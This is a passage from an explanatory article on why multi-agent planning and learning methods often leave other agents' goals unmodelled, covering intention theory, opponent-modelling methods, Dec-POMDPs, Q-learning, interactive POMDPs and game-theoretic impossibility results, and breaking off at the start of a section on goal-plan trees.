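# Modelling other agents' intentions in multi-agent systems: why it is often left out and what that costs

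## What it means to model another agent's intentions

A multi-agent system is a group of agents (robots, programs, people or a mixture) that act in the same surroundings, so that what one of them does changes what the others can achieve. Robots in a warehouse, players at a poker table and cars at a junction are all examples. An agent can build a model of another agent, which *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines as a function that takes some part of the observed history of the interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent. The prediction may be about the other agent's next action, the kind of player it is, or its current goals and plans.

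Premack and Woodruff (1978), two psychologists who studied chimpanzees, gave the name "theory of mind" to the capacity to attribute mental states such as purposes and beliefs to oneself and others. They called it a theory because mental states, including goals and plans, cannot be observed directly, and because attributing them helps to predict what others will do.

Many methods for multi-agent planning and learning do not model other agents' intentions, and often they lose nothing by it. To see when the omission matters, it helps to distinguish four things that one agent might know about another: what it wants, what it plans, what it will do next, and how it will respond to the agent observing it.

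### Goals, plans, policies and intentions

Suppose a man sees his neighbour Ruth leave her house and head towards the town centre. She may want a particular book, or she may be meeting a friend for coffee. The same action fits either goal, where a goal is a state of affairs that an agent is trying to bring about.

A plan is a structured set of steps that an agent intends to take to reach a goal, and one goal usually allows several plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe someone who has decided to read a certain book today but has not yet decided whether to borrow it from the library or buy it at a bookstore. If that is Ruth's goal, the neighbour can know it and still not know whether she will go to the library or the bookstore.

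A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. The neighbour could have one for Ruth without knowing what she wants, just from seeing her turn left on nine Saturdays out of ten. That works well until something changes. If roadworks close the street to the left, the neighbour can't tell from the old frequencies what she will do next, but someone who knows she is heading for the bookstore can expect her to go round by the next street. If the bookstore is shut, her plan fails, but someone who knows her goal can still expect her to try the library.

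Most work on artificial agents uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets it out, even an agent's strongest desire falls short of an intention, because a desire need not involve any commitment to act. Bratman, Israel and Pollack illustrate what this commitment does with the example of a person who plans to attend a meeting. She stops weighing up everything else she might do at that hour. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day on the assumption that she will be there. Agents need such commitments because their time and computing power are limited. The world changes while they deliberate, and an agent that reconsidered every question at every step would get little done.

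So intentions have to be fairly stable, though not irrevocable. In Bratman and colleagues' proposed design, a filter throws out new options that clash with existing plans, and a separate override lets some back in for consideration if they are important enough. Plans are also partial, so someone can settle on the bookstore and leave open whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. If a friend rings Ruth to suggest a swim, an observer who knows she has already settled on the book has good grounds to expect a no, while one who knows only her desires has to guess how she will weigh a swim against a book.

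Philosophers disagree about whether an agent is irrational if its intentions are inconsistent or if it drops them too easily. For predicting what an agent will do, it matters more whether that agent sticks to its plans. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), formalized this commitment by stating the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Programmers then built "belief-desire-intention" agents that store their beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data, so what such a program intends is recorded in its memory. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, complain that agents built on machine learning increasingly leave such concepts out. It is harder to determine what those agents intend.

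### Five ways to treat another agent

An agent can put different levels of effort into dealing with other agents. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms by how they cope when another agent changes its behaviour: some ignore the change, some forget old data, some prepare for one particular kind of opponent, some learn a model of the other agent, and some reason about an opponent that is reasoning about them. The division below is similar, but it is based on what the agent assumes about the other agent's goals.

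The simplest approach is to treat the other agent as part of the environment. This is sound as long as the other agent's behaviour stays the same. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how it fails. In a single round of this game, defecting always scores higher, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. An opponent defects three times out of four, whatever the learner does, and the learner finds the best reply, which is to defect every time. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, copying the learner's previous move, and constant defection now keeps both at the low score for mutual defection. The learner could not have predicted the switch from its past data. An algorithm that discounts old data will adapt sooner, but only after the change has lowered its score.

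In much work on teams, the designer writes one goal for everybody, and each agent assumes its teammates share it. Such an agent can cope with a blocked road or a broken tool, because it can work out what it would do in its teammate's place. But it cannot tell which of two equally good plans the teammate has picked, or whether the teammate has noticed that the road is blocked. Some researchers added joint intentions to address this problem, as later sections discuss.

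Game theorists more often treat the other agent as an equilibrium player. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. An agent that knows everyone's payoffs can compute an equilibrium, and can compute a new one if the payoffs change, so this treatment does extend to new circumstances. One weakness is that there may be several equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one the agents will play. For example, two people who meet in a corridor can both keep left or both keep right. Another weakness is that the other agent may not be playing an equilibrium at all. Designers of programs for games like chess long assumed a faultless opponent, but as Albrecht and Stone recount, researchers came to see that real players have biases and limited time to compute, and that a program with a model of these weaknesses can do better against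 them.

An agent can also learn the other's policy directly, without assuming anything about its goals or payoffs. "Fictitious play", a method from 1951, counts how often the other player has chosen each action. Finer versions keep separate counts for each recent history. If a prediction depends on the last n observations and each can take m values, there may be mⁿ tables to fill, and those for situations that have never come up stay empty. Similarity measures and neural networks fill some of the gaps, but Albrecht and Stone note that it is hard to generalise from observed actions when the other agent's preferences are unknown.

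The remaining approach is to treat the other agent as pursuing goals and infer them from its actions. A test from developmental psychology shows how this differs from policy prediction. In the version that *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes, infants watch an agent move repeatedly towards one of two objects, and the experimenters then swap the objects. An observer who has learned the movement expects the agent to take the old path, which now leads to the other object, while one who has attributed a goal expects it to take a new path to the old object. Inferring goals this way requires assuming that the agent acts sensibly. According to *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action*, a review of such experiments, nine-month-olds take an animated ball that jumps over a barrier to be trying to reach the ball on the far side, provided that the barrier makes the jump an efficient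 route. An observer who reasons this way will misread an agent that blunders, holds a false belief, hides its purpose or pursues a goal the observer has not thought of.

Good results do not show which of these treatments an agent is using. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) trained and prompted language models to play against various opponents. The models played better in several settings, but separate tests showed that they were still poor at predicting the opponent and tracking its beliefs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was given correct beliefs about the opponent, its predictions and choices improved. So the model could use such knowledge but lacked a reliable way to infer it from the history of play.

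### Two robots and two aisles

We can calculate the value of such knowledge exactly in a small example. Robot A has to cross a warehouse by either the left aisle, which carries no extra penalty, or the right aisle, which is longer and carries a penalty of 2. Robot B has its own goal, which puts it in the left or the right aisle with probability 1/2 each. If both robots take the same aisle, they collide and A incurs a penalty of 10.

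Without B's goal, A faces these expected costs:

- left: 0 + ½ × 10 = 5
- right: 2 + ½ × 10 = 7

Without knowing B's goal, A goes left and has an expected loss of 5. If A knows the goal before it chooses, it can always take the other aisle. Half the time B is on the left, so A goes right and loses 2. The other half of the time B is on the right, so A goes left and loses nothing. A's expected loss is then 1, so knowing B's goal reduces it by 5 − 1 = 4.

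Knowing B's goal has no value if the collision cost is 2 or less, because colliding is then no worse than taking the detour, so A goes left whatever B wants. Above that, with a collision cost of c, the value is (c − 2)/2. The value also shrinks when B is predictable. If B takes the left aisle nine times out of ten, A can go right every time at an expected cost of 3, and knowing the goal on each trip lowers that only to 1.8.

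A rough guess doesn't help much either. Suppose A infers B's goal from its first movements and is right 80% of the time, whichever aisle B is heading for. Acting on the guess gives an average cost of 3, which is 2 less than without it and half the reduction that certainty would give. At 60% accuracy, A does just as well by ignoring the guess and going left.

In this example, A needs to know B's next move, and knowing B's goal is valuable only because A can infer from it which aisle B will take. A radio message naming the aisle would be worth the same 4. Knowing the goal is more useful than knowing the aisle if a fallen pallet forces B to go another way, or if the managers add a third aisle, because A can then work out a route that B has never taken.

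The arithmetic also depends on B ignoring A. B might instead stop and wait whenever it sees A coming. If A knows this, it can go left on every trip and save the full 5 without needing to know B's goal. If A knows B's goal but not that B gives way, it keeps taking detours it does not need.

### The map of methods

Researchers have worked on versions of A's problem since the beginnings of game theory. Albrecht and Stone's survey is the standard guide to what they produced up to 2018. Fictitious play began as a way of computing equilibria. From the late 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence wrote programs to recognise plans, and others applied the idea to dialogue systems, which have to work out what a user is asking for. Work on chess and similar games supplied the term "opponent modelling", which many researchers still use even when the other agent is a partner. The survey distinguishes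 seven families of methods:

| Method | What it predicts | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction | Probabilities of the other's actions | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | The same, by weighing a list of known types | Goes wrong if the true type is not on the list, and cannot detect this |
| Classification | A label such as "aggressive", or a number | Needs much data; hard to update during play |
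| Plan recognition | The goal and, to some extent, later actions | Someone has to write the library of plans; most methods assume an agent unaware of its observer |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, from what each thinks the other thinks | Heavy computation; assumes a rational agent |
| Graphical models | Probabilities of actions, from a diagram of beliefs and preferences | Scales badly to long sequences of decisions |
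| Group modelling | The joint action, goal or plan of a team | Members depend on each other in complicated ways |

Only two of the rows, plan recognition and group modelling, list goals as an output, although some policy reconstruction methods also estimate what the other agent values. Whether the agents' goals agree or conflict mostly makes no difference to methods that predict actions from past actions, but it can matter a great deal to methods that infer intentions, because the same move means something different when it comes from a partner rather than a rival.

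Progress on one row has not always reached the others. In their 2020 guest editorial, *Special Issue on Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht, Stone and Wellman describe the area as split into many sub-communities that interact little, including computer poker, automated negotiation, simulated robot soccer, human-robot interaction and multi-agent learning.

### Whether the goal is in the agent or in the observer

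The warehouse example assumed that B has a goal for A to discover. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goals objectively. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece or any cheese, to eat now or to keep for later, or it may just want to stop being hungry. Every description fits the run, and adding conditions can always split one goal into two. They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the raw weights did no better than chance at telling which task a network had learned. This experiment supports their general claim only weakly, and less than the mouse argument does, because a goal that can't be detected in raw weights might still show in a network's activity or behaviour.

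*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar view from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. An observer can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Mathematically, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The observer therefore needs some further principle, beyond the data, to single out a meaningful goal.

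The usual candidate for that principle is usefulness, and it comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, made this into a number. They assume that an agent with a given goal prefers better actions but is otherwise as random as possible, tune the strength of that preference to fit the observed behaviour, and ask how much better the result predicts the agent's choices than a uniform guess does:

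goal-directedness = average of [log (probability under the goal model) − log (probability under a uniform guess)]

If a mouse can go in two directions and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 in natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always runs away also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's location.

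This deals with the rock and zero-reward examples, because neither attribution improves a prediction. It doesn't yet show that A should model goals, because the comparison is with a uniform guess. A table of how often the mouse turned towards the smell of cheese would score the same 0.19 without using goals. The practical case for modelling goals depends on how well they predict the mouse's behaviour when the cheese is moved to a new maze, where the table may have no entry.

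Dennett thought that goals were more than a useful projection. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by computing the physics of every moving body. If they never saw people as having beliefs and purposes, he argues, they would still miss something "perfectly objective", namely patterns in behaviour that are visible only to someone who describes it in those terms. Rajcic and Søgaard are willing to treat goals as a useful heuristic, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions and use the methods only in suitable settings. Robot A needs little more than that, because it saves 4 per trip if attributing a goal to B predicts the aisle, whatever B is really like inside.

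Two of their difficulties still remain. One is that the agents may influence each other. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse to the maze, competing for the cheese. If the first mouse moves away from the smell, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do, and the computation grows very quickly.

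The other is the level of detail in the description. Suppose B has always gone to shelf 12 and come back with a box of screws. "Go to shelf 12" and "fetch screws" fit its record equally well, but they imply different actions once someone moves the screws. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what an observer would need to identify a goal from behaviour alone: full observability, an agent that maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the freedom to design those environments and test the agent in them. Robot A cannot rearrange the warehouse to find out B's goal, but it can assign a probability to each description, as many goal recognition methods do.

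## Why many multi-agent methods leave other agents' goals out

Robot A had to guess B's goal because nobody had told it, but in many systems that researchers study, the designers supply this information. For example, one company may own both robots, write both programs and decide what both are for. This is the simplest reason for leaving goal inference out of a method, and probably the most common. The other reasons are more technical, and each holds only under certain conditions.

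### One designer sets the goal

Classical planning is the search for a sequence of actions that turns a known starting situation into one that meets a stated goal. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes each action by the facts it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. In 2008 Brafman and Domshlak, in *From One to Many*, extended the language to several agents. A problem in their version, MA-STRIPS, has four parts:

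Π = ⟨P, {Aᵢ}, I, G⟩

P is the set of facts that can be true or false, Aᵢ is the set of actions that agent i can perform, I is the set of facts that hold at the start, and G is the set of facts that must hold at the end. Only the actions belong to particular agents. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, each agent is a truck in a fleet that has to deliver packages, and no truck has a goal of its own for the others to discover. A programmer could remove the labels that assign actions to trucks and give the whole problem to an ordinary single-agent planner.

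The trucks need to know something about each other, but much less than each other's goals. Brafman and Domshlak separate an agent's internal actions, which involve only facts that no other agent affects or needs, from its public ones. Driving is internal, while loading a package at a depot where other trucks also call is public. Their planner first chooses the public actions and their times, then checks that each truck can fill in the driving between them. If a truck is to load a package at noon, some other truck must have brought it by then, and no third truck may take it away in the meantime. The first truck relies on those commitments and doesn't need to know the reasons behind them. This division also reduces the computation needed for planning, which grows only polynomially with the number of agents as long as each agent needs few public actions and the pattern of dependence between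 agents stays simple.

MA-STRIPS assumes that actions have certain effects and that the planner has complete information. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, drops both assumptions and keeps the common goal. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook he revised in September 2026, defines it as

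⟨𝕀, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩

where

- 𝕀 is the set of agents and S the set of states the world can be in
- Aᵢ and Oᵢ are the actions and observations available to agent i
- T gives the probability that a joint action (one action per agent) turns one state into another
- O gives the probability of each combination of observations after that
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking joint action a in state s
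- H is the number of steps, and γ discounts later rewards.

In a Dec-POMDP, each agent i has its own actions and observations, but all agents share a single reward function R. Every agent's goal is therefore given in the problem statement. If each agent had its own reward function Rᵢ, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game, and an agent might have to work out what the others were being rewarded for.

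In this model, an agent doesn't know what its teammates have seen. Each agent's policy maps its own history of actions and observations to an action, and the designer looks for the set of policies with the highest expected total reward. This is hard even for tiny teams. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. That gives each agent 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and the team 128² = 16,384 combinations. With a fourth step there are more than a billion. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), which first appeared more than a decade earlier, formalises the problem as deciding whether any joint policy earns at least a given total reward K. This problem is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the time an exact solution takes can grow doubly exponentially.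 Researchers who use this model therefore already have a hard problem to solve without adding unknown goals.

The model is still commonly used. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, applies it with a common reward for all agents. That assumption is reasonable when a single operator controls all the machines, but not when another company's robots use the same aisles.

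### Equilibrium instead of a model

When agents have different goals, game theorists usually start by writing those goals into the game's description as each player's payoffs. If the players know those payoffs and are rational, each can use an equilibrium to predict what the others will do without observing them.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2012; first published in 2001) uses the game of matching pennies to show when this works. Two players, here called Ann and Ben, each turn a penny to heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar from Ben if the pennies match and loses a dollar to him if they don't. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability one half. At that equilibrium, Ann can't predict Ben's next choice, but she knows the probabilities, and watching him play would teach her nothing more.

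This method hasn't dispensed with goals, because they are in the payoff table. Foster and Young's second version of the game makes that plain. Ann now wins an ice cream cone for two heads and a milk shake for two tails. Ben wins a coke if she shows heads and he shows tails, and a bag of chips the other way round. Suppose that chips are worth 3 to Ben, a coke is worth 1, and losing costs him nothing. If Ann plays heads with probability p, Ben can expect:

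- from heads: 3 × (1 − p)
- from tails: 1 × p

In equilibrium, Ann has to make Ben's two options equally good for him, or he would always choose the better one and she could exploit him. That gives p = 3/4. If Ben liked the two prizes equally, p would be 1/2. Ann therefore can't compute her own equilibrium policy without knowing how much Ben likes chips.

Knowing the payoffs is not quite enough either, even in a game with only one equilibrium. In *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) object that an equilibrium is incomplete because it doesn't specify what to do when a player believes that the others will depart from it. The objection has less force in two-player games of pure conflict such as poker, where an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent.

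### The other agent as part of the environment

An agent that knows neither the goals nor the payoffs of the others can still learn by trial and error, as though it were alone. The best-known method of this kind is independent Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of values Q(h, a), each an estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action a after history h and acts well from then on. After each step it observes a reward r and a new history h′, and corrects the entry:

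Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)]

The maximum is over the agent's possible next actions a′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, and the old value in the table. α sets how far the agent moves the old value towards the new estimate.

This formula has no term for other agents, but the reward depends on what they did. Amato explains that each entry is an average over the actions the others took when the learner chose a. This causes no problem if their policies are fixed, because the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the other agents' histories are part of the hidden state. But if the others are also learning, the quantity the learner is trying to estimate keeps changing.

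In the warehouse, while B goes left half the time, A's entry for the left aisle settles near −5 and its entry for the right aisle near −7. Suppose B then learns from the same collisions and cuts its trips down the left aisle to one in ten. The true value of going left rises to −1, and that of going right falls to −2 − 9 = −11. The aisles and penalties have not changed, but A's old data reflect B's earlier behaviour. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary, meaning that the probabilities of different results from the same action in the same situation change over time. When A adjusts, B's table becomes outdated too.

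A single Q-learner in a fixed, fully observable environment will learn the right values if it explores enough and lowers its learning rate properly. Independent Q-learners may never converge, and Amato describes which assumptions would make them converge as an open question. They often perform well anyway, which helps explain why researchers keep using them.

Even correct action values may not be enough for agents to coordinate. For example, two robots carrying a table can go round a pillar on either side, as long as both choose the same one. Each robot's values for left and right are equal, so they don't help it match the other's choice.

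Several variants of independent Q-learning try to allow for a partner's mistakes without modelling the partner. Distributed Q-learning only revises its value estimates upward, assuming that a low reward came from a teammate that was exploring or had not yet learned. If actions have deterministic results and all agents see the full state, it learns the same values as a central learner would. If results depend partly on chance, it greatly overestimates values: a lever that gives a reward of 10 once in twenty pulls ends up with a value of 10. Hysteretic Q-learning is a compromise that uses a large learning rate when a result is better than expected and a smaller one when it is worse. Lenient Q-learning ignores many of the worse-than-expected results at first and fewer as the agent gains experience of the action. None of these methods lets the learner check whether its partner actually caused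 a low reward.

Treating another agent as noise also makes information less useful. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a standard puzzle. A player faces two doors, one hiding a prize with a payoff of 10 and the other a tiger with a payoff of -100. Listening has a payoff of -1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Two growls from the left raise the probability that the tiger is there from 50% to 97%. If a second player is added and treated as noise, each door has a fixed 0.1 chance of opening each turn, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever one opens. The two growls then raise the probability to only about 95%, because the tiger may have moved between them, and the expected gain from opening the right-hand door falls from about 6.7 to 4.8.

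Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also point to a problem that gets worse in longer games. Since the 0.1 is a constant, the first player cannot revise it. If the second player is so cautious that it never opens a door, the first will keep acting as though the tiger moved every few turns.

### Partners supplied in training

If all the agents are going to learn, their designer can train them together. In this approach, called centralised training for decentralised execution, the training program can use the true state of the world and every agent's policy, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own history. Amato calls such methods the most common in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls the approach dominant in current research.

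A typical method of this kind uses a centralised critic, a function that estimates how good an action was given what all the agents saw and did. Unlike an independent learner, the critic can distinguish, for example, a collision that A caused from one that B caused. The designer discards the critic after training, so the finished agents don't need the extra information.

Self-play is another way to supply partners: an agent trains or is tested with copies of its current version as the other agents. The designer therefore does not have to collect data on real opponents or write a model of a teammate.

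Both techniques can produce agents that appear to understand each other. Robot A might learn to avoid the left aisle at certain times because B always used it then during training. A has acquired something like a model of B's habits, but only implicitly, in the numbers that make up its policy. It cannot predict what B would do if someone moved the shelves. That doesn't matter if the shelves stay put and A only works with the B it was trained with. If an unfamiliar partner replaces B, A's expectations may be wrong. A later section discusses experiments with a cooking game that measured how much this can reduce performance.

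Other systems coordinate while they run, which leaves less to predict. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, controls all its units as one central agent. The Multi-Agent Transformer, a neural network from 2022, chooses the agents' actions one after another and passes each choice to the next agent. This also shortens the search. For five agents with ten actions each, it considers 5 × 10 = 50 options instead of 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations. Amato notes that teams coordinated this way need central control or communication for as long as they operate.

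Builders of language-model systems often do something similar. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, describe designs in which a manager agent splits a task and gives each worker a role, so the workers seldom need to infer what the others are trying to do. They also report a criticism from within the field that developers usually fine-tune these models as single agents that answer a user, and that the models then do poorly at tasks that require understanding what other agents believe and intend.

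### The cost of building a model

Even when the goals are unknown and the partners are strangers, a designer may leave modelling out because it takes too much computation. Albrecht and Stone give two examples. One is learning another agent's behaviour as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. That problem is NP-complete even if an approximate answer will do, so no known method is fast in every case. The other is plan recognition, where the number of plans that fit the observations can grow exponentially when actions are nested inside larger actions at several levels.

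The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi first presented in 2005, is perhaps the clearest illustration of where the cost comes from. In an ordinary POMDP, the standard model of a single agent with incomplete information, the agent holds a probability for each possible state of the world. In the interactive version, agent i holds a probability for each pair made up of a state and a model of the other agent j:

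ISᵢ = S × Mⱼ

Here S is the set of physical states and Mⱼ the set of possible models of j. In the simple models, j acts at random or chooses each action with a fixed but unknown probability. Other models, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call intentional, describe what j believes, what it can do and observe, and what it finds rewarding, and assume that it acts rationally given these. Agent i can then learn about j's goal and beliefs at the same time. But j also models i, so j's beliefs cover both the physical state and the possible models of i. Those models include i's beliefs about j, so the nesting can continue indefinitely.

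Each time agent i acts and observes something, it has to update its beliefs about both the world and agent j. For every model of j that it considers possible, it works out what j would have done and how the world would have changed as a result. It then considers what j might have observed and how j would have revised its own beliefs after each observation. Finally, it gives more weight to the combinations of world state and model of j that best predict what i observed.

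In the two-player tiger game, each player hears growls and can also hear the creak of a door that the other has opened. If i hears no creak, j was probably listening. Whether j will open a door next turn depends on the growls j has heard, which i did not hear. To predict this, i needs a probability for each belief j might have about the tiger, and those beliefs depend partly on what j thinks i has been doing.

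Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make the calculation finite by building it up in levels. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats the other agent as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 agent has beliefs about models up to level 1, and so on. If the agent considers at most M models at each level, solving a problem nested to depth l requires solving on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 1,000 POMDPs at depth three, and even one can be intractable.

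An agent that stops at a fixed depth may fail to predict an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. The regress also ends with the assumption that independent learners make from the start, that other agents can be treated as noise, but applies it to an imagined agent several steps removed from the real one. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's calculations for the tiger game, modelling the other player explicitly gives results at least as good as treating it as noise, and usually better.

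*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full set of beliefs with a random sample. Each sampled model of the other agent contains a sample of that agent's beliefs, and so on down the levels. This approximation reduces the work of tracking beliefs, but the number of possible policies still grows as fast as before.

The computation required is a good reason to avoid deep nesting, but a weaker reason to avoid modelling goals at all. Robot A had two aisles to consider and a single probability to estimate, so it needed just one level of modelling, with B's goal as the one unknown, and that takes almost no computation. For a robot that must distinguish thousands of possible errands and faces only a mild penalty for collisions, leaving the goals out may well be the better choice.

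### What rational players cannot learn about each other

More computing power would not remove every obstacle. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that no method can learn to predict every possible opponent. For any rule that uses the history of play to forecast the probability that the opponent will choose Left rather than Right, there is a possible opponent that plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of 1/2 or less, and Right otherwise. Against this opponent, the forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every round.

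Nachbar's theorem addresses the suggestion that an agent needs to predict only plausible opponents, not every possible one. Two players know each other's payoffs and play the same game repeatedly. Each chooses the best strategy it can, given its initial beliefs about the other's strategy. Each player has a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those that depend only on the last ten moves. Nachbar requires these sets to be "neutral", which means roughly that nobody selected them with an equilibrium in mind. For example, if a strategy is in the set, the same strategy with Left and Right swapped must be too.

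Ideally, each player could learn to predict any conventional opponent, as long as it played conventionally itself, and each would have a conventional strategy that was its best choice. Nachbar proved that for a large class of games, no beliefs satisfy both conditions for both players, at least when the players care enough about the present relative to the future. In some games, including matching pennies, the result holds however patient the players are.

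Matching pennies shows why. For any conventional strategy of Ann's that does not use chance, Ben has a strategy that beats it in every round, and neutrality ensures that his conventional set includes such a strategy. If Ann could learn to predict it, she would expect to lose every time and would do better by planning to switch, so her original strategy was not her best choice. Her best choice must therefore lie outside the conventional set, where Ben may be unable to predict it. Strategies that use chance do not avoid the problem. Nachbar later proved a more general version of this result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003).

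The theorem leaves open whether rational players will learn to predict each other. Nachbar says only that failure "cannot be ruled out". The economists Kalai and Lehrer had already proved in 1993 that such players do learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Nachbar questioned whether players would have such beliefs unless they were already close to an equilibrium at the start.

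Foster and Young reached a stronger conclusion by making the payoffs private. Their model adds a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. The players know how these amounts are distributed, but each sees only its own. All players can see every action.

Suppose the play so far leads Ben, with his taste for chips, to predict that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127. Heads is then clearly better for him, so he will choose it for certain. If Ann is a good predictor, she expects this and shows heads too, so Ben's forecast was badly wrong. The same problem arises whenever one of them has a definite best move, because whichever moves they make, one of them would have done better by switching. They can avoid it only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it. With Ben's tastes, that requires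 a forecast of exactly 3/4, and if he liked chips slightly more, it would require a different number. At any point there are only finitely many forecasts he could have reached, so the probability that a randomly drawn taste fits one of them exactly is zero.

That version of the argument assumes that players care only about the current round, but Foster and Young extended the result to players who look ahead. They proved that in some games, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict its opponent, whatever the players initially believe and however they learn. They define learning to predict as making forecasts whose average squared error shrinks to zero, which allows for occasional mistakes.

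They did not prove this for all games, and it applies only to the players themselves. An outside observer may see quite regular behaviour. For example, if both players use fictitious play in matching pennies, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium. Game theorists have since found learning rules, some of them surprisingly simple, that lead to an equilibrium in every finite game even though each player uses only its own payoffs.

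These theorems are a weak reason for leaving goals out of a practical system, because they depend on two agents each trying to outguess the other. Robot B had a fixed errand and ignored A, so A's prediction could not change what B did, and A could learn B's habits in the ordinary way. The theorems are more relevant to how useful it is to know another agent's goal, since Nachbar's players know exactly what their opponents want and may still be unable to predict what those opponents will do.

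### Is it true of most methods?

Dann, Thangarajah and colleagues (2020) write in *Intention-Aware Multiagent Scheduling* that most work on scheduling intentions has dealt with a single agent that ignores the others around it. Scheduling intentions means deciding which of an agent's current plans to advance next. They are describing only their own speciality, and even there they cite work on conflicts between agents. For example, Clement and Durfee used summaries of agents' plans to find possible clashes, although their agents planned in advance for an environment that did not change.

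Extending the claim to multi-agent research as a whole would require more evidence. Albrecht and Stone's survey covers a large literature, but it includes only work in which modelling other agents plays a significant part. They also cite separate surveys of opponent modelling in negotiation, poker, robot soccer and commercial video games. Neither they nor Dann and colleagues count what share of all multi-agent papers include a model of other agents, so "most" is a judgement whose accuracy depends on the subfield.

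The claim that multi-agent methods leave out other agents' goals is well supported for intention scheduling, where researchers working on the problem say so. It also fairly describes classical planning in the MA-STRIPS style and cooperative reinforcement learning, which Amato defines as learning in which all agents share a single reward. It is wrong for dialogue systems and for much of the research on poker, negotiation and human-robot interaction. For language-model agents, the evidence is mixed. Bădică and colleagues describe many systems with assigned roles, but also a growing number of attempts to give such agents a theory of mind.

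Methods that don't infer other agents' goals don't always ignore them. A team with a common reward has no unknown goal to infer, and computing a game's equilibrium already takes every player's goal into account. The agents that do act without knowing what others want are independent learners, the single-agent schedulers that Dann and colleagues had in mind, and agents trained centrally or through self-play that then have to work with unfamiliar partners.

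## Scheduling tasks with and without knowledge of the other agent's goals

Researchers who work on intention scheduling can measure fairly directly how much an agent loses by ignoring another agent's goals. They give a search algorithm information about the other agent, withhold it from a second copy of the same algorithm, and count the goals each completes. Dann and colleagues did this in 2020 with schedulers that had correct information about the other agent's goals and plans. In three later papers, largely the same group removed that information piece by piece, until the scheduler had to infer the other agent's goals from that agent's actions.

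### Goal-plan trees

The program of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent consists mainly of some initial beliefs and a library of plans. Each plan specifies the goal it achieves, the conditions under which it applies, and a sequence of steps:

goal : conditions ← step 1; step 2; …

Once the agent has committed to a goal and picked a plan for it, it repeatedly updates its beliefs, chooses one of its intentions, and carries out the next step. A step is either an action, which changes the world directly, or a subgoal, which the agent must choose a plan for before carrying it out.

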